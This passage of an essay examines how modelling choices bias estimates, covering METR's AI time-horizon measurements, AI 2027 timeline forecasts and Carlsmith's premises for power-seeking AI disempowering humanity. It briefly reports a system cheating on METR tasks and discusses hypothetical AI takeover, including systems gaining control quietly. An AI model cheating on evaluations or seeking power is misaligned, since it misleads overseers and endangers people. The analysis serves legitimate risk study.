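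Borjas and Breznau think the earlier analysis found no effect of researchers' characteristics because it compared teams that had made the same modelling decisions. Suppose engineers who want a dam to look safe tend to leave small dams out of the data, which lowers the estimate. Among engineers who all left small dams out, this preference will seem to make no difference, because it affects the estimate through a choice they all made the same way.

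Their result depends on how they adjusted the data. Without adjustment, the average estimates were very close, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The large gap appeared only after they adjusted for discipline. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the gap to how the disciplines were grouped. Four teams were each alone in a category. Because the model gives every category its own constant, those four constants absorbed whatever the teams found, which effectively excluded 80 estimates that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl regrouped the disciplines, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights from the 2022 paper.

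In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau replied that the criticism contained no new evidence that would justify a correction. In another version of the reply, they called the claim of a coding error simply false.

Borjas and Breznau also ran 883 alternative models and found an effect of ideology, significant at the 10% level, in 88% of them. Their critics ran 84 and found no significant effect in 81, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that sides with the critics. Both sides used the same experiment, so their results differ because they considered different models reasonable. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, so reclassifying a few teams can change the answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence either way on whether ideology shapes estimates.

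A reader of the blog post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because they expect it to *reduce* support for welfare programmes. A critic therefore can't say which result a researcher would prefer without knowing why the researcher supports immigration.

### Discount rates and damage estimates

The economist Robert Pindyck made a similar criticism of models that combine the climate with the economy to estimate the cost of carbon emissions. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he called such models close to useless for policy, partly because some of their inputs are arbitrary and have huge effects. One is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a model reduces the weight of future costs. At a rate of 1%, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $370 today. At 5%, it counts as less than $8.

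Since a modeller can move the rate either way, Pindyck's charge does not by itself imply that published estimates are too high or too low. A defender of the models can reply that the discount rate is at least visible. Anyone who dislikes 5% can rerun the model with 1%, whereas a politician who judges by intuition never states how much weight the future gets. This defence works less well against Pindyck's other complaint, that the formulas linking temperature to economic damage have no theoretical or empirical foundation, because a reader who rejects such a formula may have no better one to substitute.

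### Measuring AI progress

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by the research organisation METR, reports how long a task AI systems can complete. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate these horizons. In a January 2026 note on the horizons' limitations, one of the measure's creators at METR (2026) wrote that many people overstate their precision.

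Extrapolating AI time horizons requires choosing a starting year for the trend. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubles every 89 days if the trend starts in 2024, every 131 days if it starts in 2023, and about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Over two years, these rates multiply the horizon by nearly 300, 48 and 13, respectively. Someone who wants progress to look fast will choose 2024, but so will someone with good reason to think progress sped up then, so the choice alone doesn't reveal the analyst's motive.

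Fitting the horizon also requires choices. METR fits a logistic curve to each system's success rate against task length, using about 230 tasks, and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the system's horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the original method mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made all the curves too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The mistake had raised the horizons of strong systems and tended to lower those of weak ones.

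The note then tests other reasonable choices. The horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 changes the most under them, because the model had the longest horizon at the time and few of the tasks were hard enough to show the limit of its ability.

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12 hours |
| Leave out tasks whose descriptions are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
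| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Do both | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The public tasks matter because a system might have seen them in training. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the gap mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few long public optimisation tasks.

METR reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the lengths of the rest. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse. To adjust for this, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The true reduction in the horizon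 could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

The shape of the curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its record improves. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under fifteen minutes, its estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% success at a longer task length. No task in the set takes more than thirty hours, so there is little data on long tasks to pull the curve down.

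Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems, but many of them raised the 80% horizon, the length of task that a system completes four times out of five. Other reasonable curves raised it by up to 100%. The standard method thus makes recent systems look capable of longer tasks, but less reliable, than they are. The shallow curve explains both errors, whereas a wish by METR to make AI progress seem fast would explain only the first.

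These changes generally stay within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the leading systems in 2025. A company that trained its system on the topics of those tasks could have raised the system's horizon, even by accident.

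Later in 2026, one scoring decision made a larger difference than any of these. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the system cheated. Counting those attempts as failures makes sense if the aim is to measure how much honest work the system will do. But it may understate the system's ability, because a system that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. The two higher figures are also doubtful because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

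### A parameter that can only point one way

In 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become better than the best human programmers in early 2027. Their timeline model extrapolated METR's horizons and allowed for superexponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months. The table shows how long it takes to complete seven doublings, which multiply the horizon by 128, and twenty-seven, which multiply it by about 130 million.

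| Each doubling takes | Seven doublings | Twenty-seven doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 21 months | 38 months |
| The same time | 28 months | 108 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 38 months | 484 months |

Adding a parameter that lets the doubling time shrink but not grow can only make the forecast date earlier, even if a computer picks the parameter's value at random. Any parameter whose allowed values all lie on one side of the simpler model's assumption can likewise shift the forecast in only one direction. If the silt that collects behind Lund's dam can only raise the water level, adding a term for it can only raise her estimate of the risk. A critic can predict the direction of the shift by checking which values the model allows, without knowing what the forecaster wants.

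The *AI 2027* model allowed growth to accelerate or slow down, but in the settings that one critic shared, acceleration had a 45% chance and a slowdown had 10%. For the seven doublings above, these weights give an average of about 26 months, compared with 28 for steady growth. Equal chances would give slightly more than 28, because a slowdown adds more months than an acceleration removes.

That difference is small. More importantly, acceleration limits the total time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total can never exceed 40 months, ten times the length of the first doubling, however many doublings are needed. The critic complained that the starting point therefore hardly matters. Starting from a horizon a million times shorter than today's would add about twenty doublings. With steady growth, these would lengthen the forecast by 80 months, but with accelerating growth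 they would lengthen it only from 21 months to 38. Other parts of the model shrink the difference further by assuming that AI systems will speed up AI research.

One of the forecasters first replied that the median dates in the critic's graph ran from 2027 to 2035, which he considered a large range. He later agreed that the model gave unreasonable results for very short starting horizons. The group had chosen its probability of acceleration with current systems in mind, and would have chosen a lower one for much weaker systems. He still thought accelerating growth was a serious possibility. The critic also argued that using the recent speed-up in METR's data to justify both the accelerating trend and the help from AI researchers would count the same evidence twice. The forecaster regarded them as separate mechanisms.

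Whether the forecast errs towards early dates depends on how the horizon grows. If growth is accelerating, a model that assumes steady doublings will predict dates that are too late, and the extra parameter corrects this. METR's shorter doubling time since 2024 is consistent with acceleration, but also with a single switch to a faster steady rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the measurements do not settle such questions. The forecaster then has to set the most important parameter by judgement.

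### How to show that a bias is motivated

The critic of *AI 2027* also suggested that forecasters who were not already committed to an early date would have emphasised how much depended on acceleration. The forecaster agreed that the group should have made this more prominent but said nobody had meant to hide it. The critic replied that intentions did not matter. An oversight would explain the lack of emphasis as well as a commitment to an early date would.

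Self-interest can be used to explain both high and low estimates, so it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. When AI specialists gave higher estimates of the risk from AI than skilled general forecasters did, some people suggested that the specialists had an interest in their subject seeming important. But AI developers gain money and status if the public thinks their products are safe, so self-interest could also have explained lower estimates from the specialists. The same kind of explanation would work equally well for specialists in nuclear war or climate change.

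Breznau and Borjas also accused their critics, Auspurg and Brüderl, of bias, because the two had published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile. If half of all studies were robust and the critics had picked ten at random, there would be about a one in a thousand chance that all ten were fragile. But people who check other people's work tend to choose results that already look doubtful. If each study they picked had an 80% chance of being fragile, all ten would be fragile about 11% of the time, even with no bias in the checking.

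Counting an analyst's choices is a more direct test, but it requires many of them. If she chooses the option that favours her side 60% of the time, the tally will typically be two standard deviations from an even split only after about 100 choices. Six choices that all favour her side are weak evidence, because one analyst in 64 would get the same result by tossing a coin. The right choices may also happen to favour the same side. In METR's case, most of the plausible changes to its method lowered the 50% horizon for reasons unrelated to what anyone wanted.

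A better test varies only the preference. Borjas and Breznau describe an experiment by Finseraas and colleagues, who asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate an invented study. The reviewers all saw the same research design, but were randomly assigned a conclusion that either did or didn't support left-liberal views. Those who saw the left-liberal conclusion rated the design more highly. Random assignment means that differences between the reviewers can't explain this. The difference in ratings could still come from belief rather than desire, since someone with good grounds for expecting a conclusion may reasonably suspect a study that contradicts it. The experiment also concerns how researchers judge other people's work, which may differ from how they conduct their own.

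If a forecaster has a long record, one could check whether her errors change direction when her interests do. If she underestimates the risk from her employer's dams and overestimates the risk from a competitor's, neither general optimism nor general pessimism explains both errors. This test isn't possible for estimates of extinction risk, because nobody can compare a series of them with outcomes.

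### What the remedies can do

An analyst who preregisters a study publishes her choices before she sees the data, so she can't try several options and keep the one she likes. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared ordinary psychology articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept on the basis of a research plan, before the results exist. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for ideas they already doubt, and part because journals can't reject a Registered Report for a disappointing result. The gap is still large, and in the direction one would expect if researchers and journals favour positive findings.

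Preregistration can't stop analysts from acting on a preference they have before the data arrive. Lund may already know that leaving out small dams will lower the estimate, and she can write that choice into her plan. Well-meaning analysts will also preregister different plans. Horizons' *Same data, different conclusions* reports that Schweinsberg and colleagues consider this variation a more fundamental problem than searching for a significant result, because preregistration can stop the search but doesn't make analysts choose the same plan.

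Analysts can instead report the result of every reasonable combination of choices. The six choices in the opening example give 64 combinations. Fifty of them produce a forecast between 1.9% and 12.5%, and only one produces 51%. A reader who saw all 64 would know that an analyst who reported 51% had picked the most extreme. METR's note on its assumptions did something similar and showed a direction that was not visible in the headline figure. Simmons and colleagues proposed a simpler version for experiments, in which researchers list every variable and condition and also report the results without exclusions or adjustments.

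The dispute over ideology shows how this remedy can fail. Someone has to decide which combinations are reasonable, and two sides, one with 883 models and the other with 84, reached opposite conclusions. The remedy also isn't widely used. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability*, a review across several disciplines, concludes that current research practice largely fails to deal with the problem, and that exploiting the available choices in small data sets is still an effective way to get published.

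In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. In the model with k choices, two analysts with equally strong and opposite preferences who took turns would produce an average shift of about zero. Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of viewpoints in universities, recommends such collaborations and cites Borjas and Breznau's result as substantial evidence for them, but that result is too fragile to support much.

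The football experiment offers some evidence that discussion can narrow disagreement, although its teams were not chosen as opponents. After the teams discussed each other's methods and results, the standard deviation of their beliefs fell from 1.20 to 0.70 on a five-point scale, Silberzahn and colleagues report. But people can converge on a wrong answer, and nobody knows the true effect. The critic of *AI 2027* and one of its forecasters also spoke directly. They did not agree on everything, but the forecaster called the conversation productive and planned several changes to the model.

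Analysts with opposing views can cancel only the biases that push their estimates in different directions. If two analysts with opposite hopes for AI both used METR's original curve and its estimated task lengths, each would get a 50% horizon that was probably too long.

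## What this implies for estimates of AI catastrophe

Nobody can fit a model to past AI catastrophes, so the published estimates rest almost entirely on judgement. They range from well below 1% to above 75%. A reader can still ask how a forecaster built an estimate, what they had to assume, and whether mistakes in those assumptions would make the estimate too high or too low.

### Carlsmith's six premises

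*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the best-known breakdown of the risk into premises. It covers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises |
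|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand how power would help them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
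| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Small changes would have been enough, since raising the first five probabilities by about 15% each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, gives 10.4%. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

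Yudkowsky describes three errors in the multiple-stage fallacy: adjusting too little for earlier steps, avoiding high probabilities and overlooking other routes to the outcome. Carlsmith acknowledged that all three could make his own estimate too low. His premises leave out some routes, such as somebody building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

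He also had two reasons to think his estimate might be too high. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. And the people he talked to most about AI were friends and colleagues, most of whom he knew because they already worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his six probabilities, so a reader who lowers the 5% for the same reasons may be correcting for them twice.

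To check whether the number of steps affected his estimate, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than the original. This is a weak test, though, because he was already used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

### When survival needs everything to go right

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objected that this kind of argument produces low answers whatever its subject. A forecaster who wants to appear reasonably uncertain will assign each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps multiply to 1.6% and three to 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that the estimate mostly reflected the method.

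Soares's own quick figures for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version he got 69%. The extra premises lowered his answer, as he had warned, but only by eight points. They can't explain much of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, which comes mainly from different beliefs about AI. Carlsmith, for instance, thought that a first disaster costing trillions might shock governments into action. Soares thought that an AI system able to do that much damage could probably kill everyone, and that governments would waste any warning they got.

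Carlsmith had also restated his argument in hopeful terms, giving the probability that each premise was false. This produced a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but Soares pointed out that the structure was unchanged, since humanity was still safe if any single premise failed. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive because catastrophe requires all six conditions. Soares wanted Carlsmith to consider a model in which *survival* requires several conditions instead. For example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares did not endorse the numbers, which he chose to show how such an argument feels.

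When a forecaster has little information, the estimate depends heavily on how the forecast is structured. Suppose there are three independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met. The risk of catastrophe is 12.5% if catastrophe requires all three, and 87.5% if survival requires all three.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if Soares's three conditions were not all met. If it had a 30% chance of surviving in that case, the risk of catastrophe would be 54%, rather than the 77.5% in Soares's example. Leaving out other routes to survival therefore makes Soares's figure too high, just as leaving out other routes to catastrophe makes Carlsmith's 5% too low.

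Carlsmith thinks some claims do have many separate parts, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, which deserves a very low probability. The forecaster's task is to find the breakdown that matches the claim's real structure, and to make any common cause of several premises a separate premise. He accepted one of Soares's points about correlated premises, and was considering a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and a complete loss of human power. Raising the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to 60% would bring his original estimate to 7.7%.

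### A simulation built from 42 people's answers

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, held an essay contest about the risks of AI. One entrant, a health economist, surveyed readers of three online forums and asked them to give probabilities for steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The survey had no 2070 deadline and excluded catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI. Of the 42 who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

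Treating the survey's central answers as exact gave a risk of 18.7%. The entrant then simulated 5,000 forecasters. For each one, the program picked a random respondent's answer at every step and multiplied the answers together. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was above 50%. The geometric mean of their odds gave the headline figure of about 1.6%. He concluded that the risk was probably much lower than most people who study it believe.

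The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the entrant's use of a geometric mean, which gives very low numbers much more influence than an arithmetic mean does. One very low answer is enough to make a whole product tiny. When quantities are independent, the arithmetic mean of their product equals the product of their arithmetic means, so drawing answers at random can't lower the arithmetic mean of the results. The entrant acknowledged that it stayed at around 15%.

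He had borrowed the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who used it to explain why we see no alien civilisations. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion other civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so finding none would not be surprising. The average misleads here because the question is whether any civilisations exist. An AI catastrophe, however, is a single event, and its probability is the ordinary average of the risks in the possible worlds. If a coin toss decided between a world with a 30% risk and a world with no risk, the chance of catastrophe would be 15%.

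One defense of the geometric mean is that the 42 respondents are giving noisy estimates of the same quantities, so averaging on the log-odds scale would cancel some of the noise. If so, the forecaster should average the answers to each question before multiplying. Suppose half the respondents say 10% and half say 90% to each of six questions. Averaging each question first gives 50%, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%. Multiplying randomly chosen answers first and then taking the geometric mean of the products gives only 0.07%.

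The simulation also combines different people's answers for different steps. If people who worry about one step tend to worry about every step, this mixing lowers the average, just as ignoring the shared manager did in the earlier example of a project with six conditions. The entrant warned that his method was very sensitive to such correlations.

Disagreement among 42 people is different from uncertainty in one person's mind, since one respondent may be sure of 80% and another sure of 10%. A reader who can't tell who is right may treat the spread of answers as her own uncertainty, but then her probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average of those answers. She would also need a reason to think that people who volunteer for a survey on these forums represent the range of reasonable opinion.

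The entrant's practical advice doesn't depend on the 1.6%. If the risk is either very low or very high, finding out which is very valuable. Answers about whether people could stop an AI system that was trying to take over best separated his low-risk results from his high-risk ones. Non-experts put the chance of stopping it at roughly 50%, and self-described experts put it at about 25%.

When a commenter called Carlsmith's model unusually conjunctive, the entrant replied that people who saw the risk as disjunctive should publish their own model. He had found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that kept its structure. His request is fair because readers can't check a list of routes to disaster for gaps or double counting until someone writes it down with probabilities. The commenter suspected that nobody had done this because the scenarios overlap, which makes their probabilities hard to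 combine. But the lack of a disjunctive model doesn't show that Carlsmith's structure is right.

### Combining the argument with outside evidence

Another project turned Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model in which users enter their own probabilities. The model represents disagreement among experts separately from uncertainty about the outcome. Users can also combine the argument with outside evidence, such as how often abstract, many-step predictions have failed.

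Participants in a workshop on the model wanted to give this outside evidence as much weight as the argument, which was more than the default. They noted that financial markets had not reacted as if AI would soon transform the economy, and that few people had closely examined the arguments for danger. Such evidence generally lowers the estimate, but the size of the reduction depends on the averaging method. If the argument gives 5% and the outside evidence suggests 0.1%, averaging the probabilities with equal weights gives 2.6%, while averaging the log-odds with equal weights gives 0.7%.

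The participants thought Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism because it gives humanity six chances to escape, but they did not want to replace it with one that leaned towards pessimism. They also noted that AI systems might gain control quietly and legally, without first causing $1 trillion of damage, and that rapid social change might cause a disaster without any system seeking power. Both possibilities make Carlsmith's estimate too low as a figure for all AI catastrophes.

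The third premise could lead forecasters to make the opposite error. It implies that safe systems are hard to build, but careful developers could still have built some, and those systems might help defend against the dangerous ones. A forecaster who imagines a world with only dangerous systems will assign too high a probability to the fourth and fifth premises.

### The tournament forecasts

In the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues described, participants gave direct estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They were 80 superforecasters, who had very good records on mostly short-range questions about politics and economics, and 89 experts. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

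Members of each group also disagreed with one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report the range in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters, a quarter gave 1% or more, and a quarter gave practically zero.

Participants spent months exchanging arguments and could win money for persuading others, but the organisers reported that "few minds were changed". A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

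The selection of experts could have biased the tournament's medians. About 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If people's opinions vary randomly and the most worried become specialists, the specialists' median will be too high. But if the most worried had better evidence, the same selection would make the specialists more accurate.

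The background material listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5%. One commenter suggested that the experts had stayed close to that figure. A participant who put the risk of extinction at 22% thought others had treated the published estimates of 5% and 10% as the highest a sensible person could give. An anchor at 5% raises the answer of someone who would otherwise have said 0.1% and lowers that of someone who would have said 30%. The forecasts also weren't fully independent of Carlsmith's report. One participant guessed that an eighth of his group had used its breakdown with their own numbers.

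The organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts on questions whose answers nobody could check for decades. This encourages effort if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth. But a participant who expects the others to share a mistake earns more by repeating it, so the scheme can preserve an existing bias in either direction.

The tournament's 3% is also an estimate for human extinction, while Carlsmith's estimate is for a permanent loss of human power. Some forecasters thought extinction unlikely because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. That argument lowers the probability of extinction but not of a permanent loss of power, since the survivors would still be powerless. A person could consistently accept 3% for extinction and a much higher probability for Carlsmith's catastrophe.

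### What underestimating AI progress shows

The tournament closed in October 2022, and people soon began comparing its short-range forecasts with events. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. One rough estimate put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about $60 million, so the superforecasters seem to have underestimated spending on AI.

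The commenter who raised this example added that forecasts of slow progress tend to be proven wrong first. If a milestone forecast for 2050 arrives in 2024, the error is clear in 2024, but if one forecast for 2030 arrives in 2050, nobody can be sure of the error until 2030 has passed. Early checks will therefore expose more errors by forecasters who expected slow progress, even if those who expected fast progress are equally inaccurate.

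Suppose the superforecasters did underestimate AI progress in general. To see how far this affects their estimate of extinction, one can split it into two factors (ignoring the small risk from less capable AI):

P(extinction from AI) = P(powerful AI) × P(extinction | powerful AI)

Underestimating progress makes the estimated probability of advanced AI by a given date too low. The probability that such AI causes a catastrophe depends on whether developers can control it and whether governments respond, and a record of predicting training costs is poor evidence about either.

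In a later question, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AI reaches roughly human-level general ability, or transforms the economy, by 2070. So even if they had become certain of rapid progress, their estimate would have been only a third of the experts' 3%, which would presumably also have risen under the same assumption. Underestimated progress is a reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.38%, but most of the difference between that and an estimate like Soares's depends on beliefs about what powerful AI would do.

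### The starting point decides the direction

Suppose a reader regards 5% as a sincere but noisy estimate. As with Lund's estimates of dam failure, the best correction moves it towards the reader's starting point, which is the probability they thought was right before seeing the estimate. The table applies the earlier formula on the log-odds scale. "Spread" is how far the reader thinks the true risk could be from the starting point.

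| Starting point | Noise half as large as the spread | Noise equal to the spread | Noise twice the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.7% | 19% | 36% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

A reader whose prior probability of AI catastrophe is 50% should adjust a 5% estimate upward, and a reader whose prior is 0.1% should adjust it downward. If extra free parameters make the estimate noisier, both readers should move it further toward their priors. Learning that a model has twenty free parameters instead of two can therefore drive the two readers further apart, even if neither thinks the forecaster is biased.

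The formula assumes that the forecaster hasn't already allowed for a starting point. Carlsmith had made some allowance for the general unreliability of such arguments, so a reader should apply less than the full correction to his 5%.

An engineer can look up how often similar dams have failed, but people who estimate AI catastrophe disagree about what counts as similar. Someone who compares it with past predictions of technological doom will start with a very low probability. titotal's 50,000-fold correction depends on a low starting probability of this kind, spread across many possible threats. Someone who compares it with humans displacing less intelligent species, or who accepts Yudkowsky's comparison with a rocket that explodes unless every part works, will start much higher.

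One critic of Carlsmith asked why his model assumes that humanity is safe by default. A defender answered that nobody had successfully argued for disaster as the default either. Neither default can be justified just by calling it neutral, because the starting probability depends on how the possible outcomes are divided. Someone who treats "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as equally likely starts at 50%, but someone who treats one kind of catastrophe and nine kinds of survival as ten equally likely outcomes starts at 10%. Anyone who claims that a published estimate is too low or too high therefore has to defend a starting point with evidence about AI or comparable events.

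### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past events, derive the probability from a reliable theory, or rely on personal judgement supported by a good record. For asteroid impacts, scientists can combine the first two, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophe has no close precedent and no comparable theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement to rely on.

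They then argue that no record can show whose judgement to trust, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who overestimate rare risks. In their example, the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Two forecasters know all of these probabilities, but one never reports less than 1%. With logarithmic scoring, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each to show reliably that the other forecaster is better.

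This calculation overstates how hard detection is, because it assumes that the two people answer different questions, so luck affects their scores differently. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%. Large overestimates are even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If the true chance were 1%, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened. But Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection still applies, since someone who forecasts 300 other rare events well may not forecast AI catastrophe well.

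They also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Within the AI safety community, a high estimate can show commitment. They add that a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule, so an unsure forecaster does best to report the top of her range. That last claim is wrong as stated, because she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of her range, as their footnote says. The mean may be far above the median, but calculating expected loss requires the mean.

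Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low. They find these less persuasive and set them aside, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That principle is about government and doesn't make the estimates more likely to be too high, so someone could accept it and still think the risk is 10%.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or, as they also claim, that it would probably make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

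Another reader thought the probabilities were even less useful than the essay claimed. The chance of an asteroid disaster if nobody intervenes is well defined, but AI has no such baseline because companies work on controlling their systems as a normal part of making a product. Two forecasters may give different numbers because they assume different amounts of safety work. A government that wants to know what a new law would change needs estimates of the risk with and without it. This is a good reason to ask for conditional forecasts, but it does not show that they are impossible.

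Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record. Even these forecasts leave many questions unanswered. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast of over 1,300 people put the chance of human-machine "intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

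### Decisions when both 0.1% and 10% are credible

Suppose an official finds two estimates of the probability of catastrophe, 0.1% and 10%, equally credible. Her own probability is then their mean, 5.05%. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the expected loss is $5.05 trillion. Using the geometric mean of the two estimates, 1%, would give an expected loss of $1 trillion.

A third, equally credible estimate of one in a million would lower the mean to 3.4% and the geometric mean to 0.05%. Using the geometric mean would therefore let a single extreme sceptic nearly cancel everyone else's concerns. The official should give less weight to estimates she finds less credible. If she thinks the 10% estimate has a one in ten chance of being the right one, and the 0.1% estimate has a nine in ten chance, the weighted mean is 1.09%.

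She may not need a precise figure. A $100 billion measure that would halve the risk is worth it if the risk is above 0.2%. Both tournament medians are above that, so the experts and the superforecasters could agree on the measure while disagreeing about the risk. If it cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 2%, and the disagreement would matter. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various disasters, both groups gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of eight.

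This reasoning requires a finite loss. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people count everyone who might ever live among the victims of extinction. The loss can then become so large that almost any probability justifies almost any measure, so it no longer matters whether the estimate is 0.1% or 10%.

High stakes are a reason to act on a small probability, but they don't make the probability larger. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 5% but reports 20% because being wrong would be terrible. An official who multiplies 20% by a loss of $100 trillion will get an expected loss of $20 trillion instead of $5 trillion, because the stakes are counted twice. Even if she suspects the exaggeration, she can't correct for it without knowing its size.

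A reader of Carlsmith's report was more worried about the opposite habit. Organisations concerned about AI had often published a cautious minimum, such as "at least 10%", because it was easier to defend and high enough to justify their work. People then remembered the minimum as the estimate. Carlsmith answered that what to prepare for is a separate question from how likely it is, and that he had tried not to shade his numbers in either direction.
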